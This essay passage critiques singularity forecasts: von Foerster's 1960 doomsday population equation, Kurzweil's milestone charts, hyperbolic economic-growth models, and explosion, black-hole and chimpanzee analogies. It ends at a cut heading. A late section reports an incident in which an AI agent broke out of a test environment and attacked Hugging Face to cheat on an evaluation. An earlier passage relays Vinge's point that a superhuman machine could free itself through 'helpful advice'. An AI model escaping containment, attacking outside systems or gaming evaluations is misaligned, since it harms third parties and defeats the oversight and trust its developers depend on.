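N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the date when the formula becomes infinite. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date because it follows the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the population and p is about 2. It typically differed from the population estimates by only 7%. The table compares the formula with the population in later years.

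| Start of year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the world population at around 8.3 billion a month before that date.

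Von Foerster and his students assumed that the human population's growth rate rises with its size. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth and their numbers level off. The researchers reasoned that people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and that a larger coalition may be more effective. Their only evidence for the assumption was how well the resulting formula fitted.

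It fits the distant past badly. The authors noted that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

### Joke, warning or forecast?

The calculation gave 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. The exact day, November 13, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the population scientist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

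That margin covers error in the date, but not the possibility that population follows a different kind of curve. Even if the curve reached infinity in 2032, the end of the margin, it would give about 25 billion people at the start of 2025, three times the real number.

Demographers objected at once. One of them, Ansley Coale, wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his colleagues had taken the paper as a joke, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. The authors replied that human population growth is more complicated than that of fruit flies, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist for help with the equations. Others pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn expected the forecast to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate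 its unreliability", according to a *Science* news report reprinted in part in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026).

Dorn's forecast did worse than the one he mocked. World population stayed above the formula's predictions for more than thirty years, and Willms (2010) found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above them in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

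It remains unclear how much of this von Foerster believed. MacEachern (2026), a historian who drew on von Foerster's papers, notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that he had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print, he wrote a withering reply, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke too.

The economist Javier Birchenall recently called the equation's failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, answers that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected society to regulate itself. Von Foerster's paper partly supports this reading. Its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and its last page proposes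 a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady. But while the birthday was a joke, von Foerster and his co-authors defended the curve in earnest. They wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and that they had considerable confidence in technology keeping everyone fed for at least three more generations.

### When the fit broke

*Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), also by MacEachern, dates the failure to about 1993, when the population began to fall behind the forecasts. That date is correct for population size, but the growth rate diverged from the forecasts much earlier.

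The formula predicts an annual growth rate of about 1 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.5% in 1987. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1987. So population growth stopped accelerating within a decade or so of publication, and the population stayed ahead of schedule for another twenty years only because it had built up a lead. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists later checks of the equation in *Science*, including one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

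The nine-month limit does not explain why the formula failed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The doubling time would have become shorter than a pregnancy only in 2025. A stricter biological limit would not have ruled out the formula much earlier. Women of child-bearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so if each of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula did not require growth that fast until about 2023. The critics had shown that an infinite population was impossible, which nobody disputed, but their argument did not rule out the growth the formula predicted for the first sixty years.

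It stopped because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. That is a little unfair, since the peoplo-stat was meant to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the global rate is now slightly less than half that level. Von Foerster and his coauthors thought this would need something like legislation or heavy taxes on large families, but in most countries it happened without either.

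### A new curve for the same data

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using population data from 10,000 BC to 2023, and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole record. Until about 3000 BC, the population grew roughly exponentially and extremely slowly, taking about three thousand years to triple. Growth then sped up gradually. Around 1700, the number of people added each year jumped about fourfold. The population followed a hyperbola like von Foerster's only from then until 2000, and that hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030.

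Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In support, he shows that from 1700 to 2000 the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide was proportional to the rise in population. This is consistent with each driving the other, but also with a larger population simply burning more fuel.

Yakovenko's explanation for the break after 2000 is more speculative. On a hyperbola, the characteristic time of growth equals the time left before the infinity, so it was 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years a century later. He argues that it cannot keep shrinking once it is comparable to a human lifetime, just as the regular patterns of turbulence in a fluid stop at some smallest scale. This analogy from physics does not explain why couples in Korea or Italy want fewer children. The growth rate had also been falling for three decades before the date he gives.

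Yakovenko rejects the infinity and instead fits a new curve with a peak. He predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030, then a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. He uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' and put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023. If that number rises by 70 million a year, close to the recent pace, it will pass his maximum at about the end of 2025. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw (2026) uses another curve and projects 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. Yakovenko and Bradshaw both use data that include the slowdown in population growth, but their forecasts differ by almost four billion people.

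The date at which the original curve reaches infinity is no better fixed. It is uncertain by decades, even though the curve can closely match two thousand years of history. Yakovenko mentions an earlier study of data up to 2000 in which dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all fitted decently with small changes to the exponent. In a physics tutorial, *End of the world in 2026?*, readers can try 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which also gives a reasonable fit.

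### Kurzweil's curves and the choice of milestones

Kurzweil's version covers technology as a whole. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each stage of evolution or technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress is exponential and the exponential growth rate itself rises. When one technology nears its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

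Some of Kurzweil's graphs plot quantities that anyone can check, such as how many calculations per second a thousand dollars buys. These show real and remarkably steady improvement in computing. But there is no unit for measuring "years of progress", so to show that progress in general accelerates, he relies on charts of milestones such as the origin of life, the first mammals, language, farming, printing, and the computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows how long it took for the next to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line.

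A list of events can produce that line without any acceleration in history. Suppose somebody picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of its age, so the points lie on a straight line. The compiler only has to remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, as everybody does. Plotting gaps against ages also limits how far the points can stray. An event from a thousand years ago cannot be followed by a gap of more than a thousand years, so no point can lie far above the line. On a scale running from ten years to billions, an error by a factor of two is hard to see.

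Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked convenient events by combining fifteen lists, from sources including encyclopaedias and museums. This addresses one person's bias but not a bias all the compilers share. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that, because the chart measures time before the present, the line reaches zero at whatever moment its author calls the present. Someone drawing it in 1900 would have found the singularity due in 1900. The milestones therefore do not support 2045 in particular.

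Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had assembled much of the milestone data that Kurzweil used and became one of his sharpest critics. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted thirteen sets of milestones with both an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and eventually levels off. He preferred the logistic curve, which implies that the pace of change has already peaked and will decline.

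Modis was right that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the milestones can neither rule out a levelling-off nor establish one. His forecast has all the weaknesses of the list it relies on. The choice of events is still a matter of taste, and so is his assumption that they are all equally important. He also inferred that we are roughly halfway through the lifetime of the universe, but a list of inventions and fossils is weak evidence for that. The pace at Anthropic recently doubled, which one would not expect just past a peak, though a single company is a narrow test of a claim about all of history.

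### Economic growth over thousands of years

Economists have tried to improve on extrapolation by modelling the mechanism behind population growth. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use. A larger population then advances technology faster, and better technology feeds more people. If living standards stay near subsistence, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is almost exactly von Foerster's equation. Kremer found that this relationship roughly held from prehistory until well into the twentieth century.

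Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut several human populations off from one another. He reasoned that the larger ones should have advanced faster. Consistent with this, by 1500 Europe, Asia and Africa together had the best technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the inhabitants had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as size, but this is still better evidence for the feedback than another close fit would be.

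In Kremer's fuller model, families have fewer children once they are rich enough, so the model does not predict an infinite population. Its predictions have held up well since, but Kremer was writing long after population growth had begun to slow.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson treated the same kind of record as a series of jumps in the growth rate, fitting two million years of world output with three modes of steady growth. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming, and was heading for a doubling every six years under industry. Because each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before, he suggested that another might appear within a century and double the economy in days.

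Hanson said the data suggested this only "weakly", which is fair, since the forecast rests on two transitions. His deadline is more than seventy years away, but his figure for industry can already be checked, and it looks wrong. Doubling every six years requires growth of about 12% a year, and the world economy has grown about 3% a year since he wrote.

David Roodman returned to a single accelerating curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and included random shocks, so the model yields a range of dates instead of one. The median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods. He also showed that the economy could collapse instead in a version of the model with limited natural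 resources.

The projection can be checked well before 2047. If the economy followed a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in that year, it would be growing by nearly 5% a year now and by 10% in 2037. Actual growth is lower, at about 3%. Random shocks could explain a gap of this size, but they will be a poor explanation if growth is still 3% in the late 2030s.

Hanson and Roodman could describe growth so differently partly because the early data are thin, since nobody counted the world's population or output in 5000 BC. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that figures from before about 1500 are too unreliable to show continuous acceleration, and that the record fits a few separate jumps, such as the Industrial Revolution, at least as well. Yakovenko's break around 1700 also fits the idea of separate jumps. If growth came in jumps, there is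 no continuous curve to extend, and the date of the next jump depends on what causes it.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in present-day statistics. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) concentrates on whether computers and software can substitute for other inputs. If they can, then as computing gets cheaper, it should account for more of the economy, productivity growth should rise, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital. Most of his tests were negative. Those that pointed towards a singularity, such as capital's slowly rising share of income, implied that it was about a century away or more.

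This method is better than fitting a hyperbola because each test can fail separately, showing which part of the argument is wrong. However, AI could transform research inside a few laboratories for some years before national statistics showed any effect, and Nordhaus's data end before today's AI systems existed. His result is therefore good evidence that no singularity was under way in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

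### Did falling birth rates cut the loop?

The blogger Scott Alexander has proposed an explanation for the failed curve that connects it with AI. For most of history, he argues, wealth supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more wealth. The world economy's doubling time shrank on a path that pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 growth stopped accelerating, because richer families were having fewer children. Machines such as tractors replaced some of the missing labour but couldn't invent things. AI systems perhaps can, in which case money would once again buy more researchers and the acceleration could resume.

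This explanation has support beyond the growth curve itself. Birth rates did fall as incomes rose, and Kremer's isolated regions are some evidence that the rest of the loop was real. If the explanation is right, growth should not return to its old acceleration while research depends on the number of people.

The American research effort that Bloom and his colleagues measured grew far faster than the population, yet productivity growth did not increase. This is a problem for the historical argument, because the extra researchers should have revived the loop if it had only lacked researchers. Alexander accepts that ideas get harder to find, which probably explains the shortfall. But then a new supply of researchers from AI may not be enough, since AI would have to add them faster than ideas become scarce. The historical argument therefore still depends on r, which it had seemed to make unnecessary.

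The explanation can also protect the theory of the loop from contrary evidence. If AI speeds up the economy, supporters can say the theory is right, and if it doesn't, they can say some other link must have broken. Any failed hyperbola can be defended this way, much as Chalmers's conclusion survives anything that counts as a defeater. Supporters could prevent this by naming in advance a result that would count against them, such as a decade in which AI does nearly all research, on growing numbers of computers, while the world economy still grows at 3% a year.

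Even if Alexander is right, the old dates still do not hold. The curve up to 1960 reflected how fast people have children, raise them and invent things. An AI system can be copied in seconds, but it needs chips, electricity and funding. A loop built on AI would run at its own speed, which past population growth cannot predict. At most, history gives some support to the claim that more researchers produce faster progress.

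### Why a date and a smooth curve persuade

Von Foerster's paper would have had the same merit if its title had been "Population may become unsustainable in the 2020s", but hardly anyone would remember it. MacEachern told Gibbs that most readers get lost in the mathematics, and that the fixed date and the talk of being squeezed were so unforgettable that they made the analysis memorable too. The authors took some care over this wording. In the drafts, they first had humanity "choke" to death, then changed it to "be squeezed".

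Friday the 13th serves a purely rhetorical purpose. An exact date suggests an exact method, but even if the formula was right, the method gave an eleven-year range. A date does have the merit of letting everyone see when a forecast has failed. A prediction that growth will "eventually" become unsustainable still could not be proved wrong today.

The paper's quieter claims were more persuasive. It said that it had to extrapolate only 4% beyond its last observation. That is true in years, since 68 is a small fraction of two millennia, but very misleading when measured in people. By the paper's own formula, the population had doubled about five times since the time of Christ and would double infinitely many times before the end of 2026. The paper also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. All three would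 have needed a formula chosen in 1960 because it fitted the data up to 1958, and none of them could have checked it against the years that mattered. The shrinking errors are therefore not evidence that the formula passed three tests, although they make it sound as if it had.

A close fit also feels like an explanation. With three adjustable numbers and 24 points that mostly rise faster and faster, a formula of this kind was likely to fit well, and the fit could not show whether the cause of the acceleration would last. Readers who find compound growth hard to picture may be especially inclined to trust the curve. In 1960 the most useful evidence about 2026 was how many children people wanted and whether they could get contraception, rather than the population totals. In a letter MacEachern found among von Foerster's papers, a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him that November that overpopulation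 would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wished for.

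## Explosions, black holes and chimpanzees as analogies

Many singularity arguments rely on comparisons with something familiar rather than on a fitted curve, which at least gives a date that people can check. When Vinge asked what would happen a month or two after superhuman intelligence arrived, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to." An analogy is substantive if whatever caused the outcome in the familiar case is also present in the new one. Otherwise it is probably rhetorical, because readers attribute properties of the familiar case to the new one without any argument for doing so.

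### The explosion

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" compares machines that design better machines with burning gunpowder or splitting atoms. The important similarity is feedback, because heat from one burning grain lights the next, just as each machine in Good's argument designs its successor. Feedback is a good reason to expect more improvement than a single invention would bring.

The word "explosion" also suggests that the process will be sudden and destructive, but feedback need not be either. Interest on savings earns further interest, yet the account takes decades to grow large. Yudkowsky describes the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its intensity doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The speed of feedback depends on the size of the gains and the time each round takes, and the word "explosion"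 indicates neither.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2008 debate with Hanson, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They used "foom" to mean a burst of self-improvement, and Yudkowsky remarked that a sufficiently slow one "is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson replied that most fooms may therefore be slow, so anyone who expects a fast one needs a specific argument for it. He was right, and the 2013 paper tries to supply one. It calls the milder case, in which growth speeds up only gradually, "intelligence combustion".

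Yudkowsky has long warned about dangerous AI, but he writes that a hard takeoff is not necessarily bad, because the outcome depends on the AI's goals. If Good had written "intelligence boom" instead of "intelligence explosion", his reasoning about growth would be the same, but the conclusion would sound less threatening. Showing that the process would be dangerous requires separate arguments about the machines' goals and whether people could control them.

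Explosions also have properties that, if AI shared them, would weaken the case for alarm or for lasting growth. Uranium does not resist its operators, but an AI might work around an obstacle, as Yudkowsky points out. Explosions use up their fuel and stop, often within a fraction of a second. People who use the comparison to argue that AI will grow quickly seldom mention how soon explosions end, although growth in AI could also run into a limit.

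### The black hole

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole. Nothing that crosses it can get back out, including light, so people outside cannot see in. The singularity lies deep inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. There is no such breakdown at the horizon, where general relativity still works. A person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon.

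The singularity and the horizon therefore imply different things about the future. Our models would stop working at a singularity, but they may still work beyond a horizon, where we cannot see what is happening.

Vinge's short 1983 piece used the centre of a black hole as its analogy. His 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons, but the "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers ran into is like a horizon, and the point where "our models must be discarded" is like a singularity. Readers understandably confuse the two, especially since a black hole's horizon hides its singularity. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* says Vinge compared the technological singularity to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", although the edge is where the horizon is.

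In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied that by "singularity" he meant a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. He did not think anything would become infinite, and called that implication probably the word's greatest weakness. This is a much more modest claim than the opaque wall, because it allows that what lies beyond can still be described.

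In the discussion that followed, Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see the event as more of a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", because people had adapted to earlier technological horizons and he expected this change to be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also suggests that the same person arrives on the other side, which Vinge doubted. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. His reasons concern how large the change would be, not whether it would be sudden or unavoidable.

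The image has since changed again. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), an essay by the head of OpenAI, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing returns from beyond an event horizon, so this implies that nobody can now stop the process. The essay gives reasons to expect rapid progress, but no reason to think people could not halt it. Fortune (2025) took the horizon to be the point where AI begins to improve itself, which has no counterpart in a black hole. Altman also describes progress as a smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If the curve looks the same from every point, no point on it can correspond to an event horizon.

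### Is the future beyond the horizon unknowable?

Vinge's essay predicts fast networks and much else about a world that is supposed to be unknowable. He expects minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves, and he thinks people could live as long as the universe lasts. He also argues that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, because it would think of "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Much of his warning depends on this prediction about what a superhuman mind would do. Altman, who writes that we are already past the event horizon, predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and "swim in lakes".

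People can reasonably make such forecasts while being very uncertain, because they may be able to predict the broad outcome without knowing the details, as with Deep Blue. But accepting this means giving up the claim that the future is unknowable. When someone on the 1998 mailing list argued that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy, Hanson answered that there was "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

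Vinge compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected, in Vinge's summary, that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. A goldfish can't understand even a simple explanation, so the comparison holds only if human understanding has a limit of the same kind. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this objection. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he thought a milder claim, that progress would be less knowable than in the past, was very credible. He added that if the transition were slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death", which could be true only if speculation can tell us something about them.

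If the strong claim were true and we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no grounds for expecting either extinction or a golden age. A writer who calls the future unknowable and then predicts that it will be terrible has made a forecast without defending it.

It is also hard to say what would refute the strong claim. A strange future would confirm it, and if the future turned out to be familiar, believers could say that the singularity had not happened yet. Michael Lorrey, quoted in den Otter's (1998) mailing-list reply, argued that people would see further ahead as they became more intelligent, so the singularity would always be in the future and "will NEVER be reached". No observation could count against a singularity of that kind, whereas Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 can turn out to be wrong.

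The lack of an agreed test now causes practical confusion. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Within days, Elon Musk and Altman each said that we were in the singularity. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the AI had not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself. Jackson defined the singularity differently, but he did not dispute that the models had crossed a boundary. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that on Altman's gradual version, each new capability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

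Vinge did better by naming symptoms to watch for. In the 1998 replies, he wrote that if programmers kept building large systems by deterministic methods, he would bet on progress stalling. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was likely, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. By the early 2010s, researchers were getting their best results in tasks such as image recognition from neural networks, which they train instead of programming line by line. This good forecast counts in favour of Vinge's understanding of computing, but it doesn't test the opaque wall, which was supposed to come later.

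### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky used the gap between chimpanzees and people to argue that small changes in a mind's design can have vast effects. By his figures, the two species share 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, but only humans build cities. He guesses that one improvement led to another. Modelling other individuals may have helped our ancestors model themselves and so made language possible, and language may have led to politics and a greater need to outwit rivals. He admits that the fossil record does not show what happened in what order.

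Yudkowsky's 2013 paper adds an argument about timing. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence had been far harder than the last. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified", but it is relevant evidence. Chalmers's amplification premise would fail if gains in intelligence always brought sharply diminishing returns, and in human evolution they apparently did not.

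The comparison between chimpanzees and humans does not show that equally steep gains are possible above the human level. It also does not support a takeoff within days, since the change took millions of years. A genetic difference of 5% is a poor measure of how much the brain changed. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the cause looks larger than the genetic figure suggests.

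Yudkowsky also presented the argument as a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence and are wondering what early humans might achieve. The Skeptic insists that chimpanzees will do anything humans can do "95% as well". Readers know that humans went on to far outperform chimpanzees, so the Skeptic looks foolish from the start. The dialogue is a fair reminder that a reasonable-sounding doubt can be wrong, but Yudkowsky chose a case in which the doubt was wrong.

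In a passage from his book, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Hanson replies that people outdid other primates mainly by sharing culture. He thinks this plausibly involves a threshold. If each generation learns slightly more than it forgets, knowledge accumulates, so a small difference in brains could eventually make an enormous difference in results. He also compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where many useful details matter more than the overall design.

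The timing of human history supports him. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but has farmed for only about 12,000, so better brains cannot fully explain farms and cities. But culture alone is not enough either, since the chimpanzees that psychologists raised in their own homes in the twentieth century never learned to talk.

If Hanson is right, we should not expect AI to make the same jump, because models trained on human writing start with the culture that people took so long to accumulate. There could still be another threshold, because copies of an AI system can share what they learn far more directly than people can. Hanson also says that the difference between humans and other primates at first allowed only faster innovation, not better performance. That supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Hanson's, since an intelligence explosion requires faster innovation.

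Hanson's stronger argument is about who would benefit. Chimpanzees could not copy the genes behind human brains, but people have always copied one another's inventions, which limits how far an inventor can get ahead. Yudkowsky answered that people could not simply install an improved brain algorithm. Hanson asked why other AI systems couldn't. The answer depends on how well AI developers keep secrets and how quickly their rivals catch up, and evidence about apes has no bearing on either.

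Hanson's passage gives fifteen reasons against an explosion confined to one project, most of them in one clause each. This is also a rhetorical weakness, because the length of the list is persuasive in itself. A reader of Muehlhauser's blog complained that the cited studies did not support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

### Which comparisons to trust

This disagreement rested on another about how to reason about something new. Hanson argued that every comparison picks out some features and ignores others, and that the right features depend on the question. The length of a hammer and the weight of its head matter for judging how hard it hits, but its colour and texture matter for judging whether it would look good on a wall, and for that question a mask might be a better comparison than another tool. For AI, Hanson trusted the concepts that economists use to study growth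 and innovation, which he said had been "vetted over decades by thousands of researchers". Using those concepts, he thought the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to the creation of machine minds.

Yudkowsky replied that putting those events and self-improving AI in one category "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there", and asked why they belonged together. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from its past victims or from knowledge of how it acts on nerves and muscles. The second method can work even for a poison nobody has drunk. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, nothing before the first living thing resembled it as a whole, but its atoms behaved like any other atoms.

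Yudkowsky is right that a category needs a reason, and the best reason is a shared cause. But identifying a cause requires evidence. Pharmacologists learned how poisons act by studying many cases, whereas nobody in 2008 had studied a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's causal account was therefore largely untested, and Hanson's category contained only a few events. Direct measurements of AI research are now better evidence than either.

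An analogy can still establish that something is possible, as the evolution of human intelligence does for steep returns. It is much weaker evidence of how likely or how fast the same thing would be elsewhere. Vinge's case for sudden change, for example, rested mostly on analogy with past progress, as he acknowledged. People solve problems far faster than natural selection does because they can imagine outcomes instead of living through them, and Vinge expected machines to run such simulations faster still. Hanson objected that Vinge had offered no analysis to show why changes that most people think possible over a billion years should take only a few years. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would ever reach a human insight, which suggests that speed is not all that matters.

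These questions help in judging an analogy:

- **What caused the outcome in the familiar case?** If culture explains most of human success, a comparison based on brain design is weaker than it looks.
- **Is there separate evidence that the new case has the same cause?** Feedback in AI research is now measurable, so nobody needs gunpowder to establish it.
- **What else does the image suggest?** "Explosion" adds speed and damage, and "event horizon" adds that there is no way back.
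- **Which properties of the familiar thing has the writer left out?** Explosions burn out, and a traveller may cross a horizon without noticing.
- **Who chose the cases, and did they already know the result?** Human evolution is one case, and everybody knows how it turned out.
- **What would count against the claim?** A dated forecast or a list of symptoms can fail, but a horizon that always recedes cannot.

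## Stories, scenarios and religious form

Unlike an analogy, a story puts events in order and gives them an ending, so a reader can follow it to its conclusion without noticing which steps had reasons behind them. In *The Myth of Techno-Transcendence*, a dissertation on singularity rhetoric, Harris (2014) argues that people turn to stories about the future because technology is changing fast and they can't learn from technical writing what the changes will mean. Harris says advocates of the singularity combine technical and mythic reasoning and describe rationality in religious terms. Critics who fear it answer with cautionary allegories in which AI brings doom, so both sides tell stories in which the singularity happens.

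Kurzweil's books combine technical reasoning, such as his charts of computing prices, with mythic reasoning, such as his prediction that intelligence will spread through the universe until the universe wakes up. The charts are good evidence that computing gets cheaper, but they provide almost no evidence about the fate of the universe. Checking a chart may nevertheless lead a reader to trust the prediction more than it deserves.

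*The Singularity Prophets* (Current Affairs, 2020) quotes a cautionary parable by Bostrom in which humanity is a school bus "accelerating down a mountain road", full of squabbling children and with no one in the driver's seat. The parable presents three disputed claims as facts: that progress is accelerating, that it leads somewhere dangerous and that no one is in control. It explains Bostrom's view without giving any reason to accept it.

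### The apocalyptic pattern

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) makes the most detailed comparison with religion. Geraci, a scholar of religious studies, compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
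|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit what minds can learn, and then die |
| What will end it | God, soon | The evolution of technology, soon |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | A machine or a simulation |
| The dead | They rise again | Computers simulate them |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Progress is inevitable |

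Geraci does not accuse either writer of hiding this. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. Geraci also leaves open whether the predictions will come true.

The parallel with apocalyptic texts is close for these books but much weaker for the argument about machines that design better machines. Good's paragraph and Chalmers's three premises do not mention uploaded minds, risen dead or a paradise. They share only the expectation of a great change with those texts, and Chalmers allows centuries for it and lists ways it could fail to happen. Even if mind uploading is a religious hope in technical language, that is little evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

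Geraci uses Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, made objects as well as natural ones can hold sacred power, and priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots. Popular Japanese writing tends to present robots as companions, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil expect machines to replace our bodies. This is reasonable evidence that religion affects how people feel about robots. Showing that it also affects beliefs about an intelligence explosion would require comparing how fast Japanese and American researchers expect AI to improve, which Geraci does not do.

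### The charge of faith

The logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors argued in 2012 that belief in the singularity rests on faith. They compared it with belief in Christian miracles, because both concern events that are momentous, unseen and remote in time. They found no support for belief in the singularity, either from observation or by deduction from secure premises, and concluded that believers are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They did not conclude that the singularity will never happen.

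"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" argues that this belief is an act of faith, partly because Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, is not certain. The human mind might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can, and then machines could never match it. This is logically possible, but it shows only that the premise could be false. A weather forecast could be false too, and people don't call believing one an act of faith. The charge of faith applies only to people who had no evidence for their belief, or who were much more confident than their evidence allowed.

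That described many people in 2012, but it describes fewer today because researchers can now observe AI speeding up AI research. They cannot yet observe whether each gain will lead to a larger one, so great confidence either way still goes beyond the evidence. Vinge replied to Bringsjord that pure deduction is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

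The philosopher Diane Proudfoot made a related charge against the hope of living forever as software. She suggested that its appeal may come from the fear of death, citing psychological research on how people defend themselves against that fear. She noted, however, that the psychology of believers does not make the singularity hypothesis false, any more than it makes religion false. She also argued that if a computer file could preserve a person, engineers could run the file on two machines, and the two resulting people could not both be the original. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's promise of immortality but not for Good's argument, since a copied mind could design machines whether or not it was the original person.

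### When the origin of a belief matters

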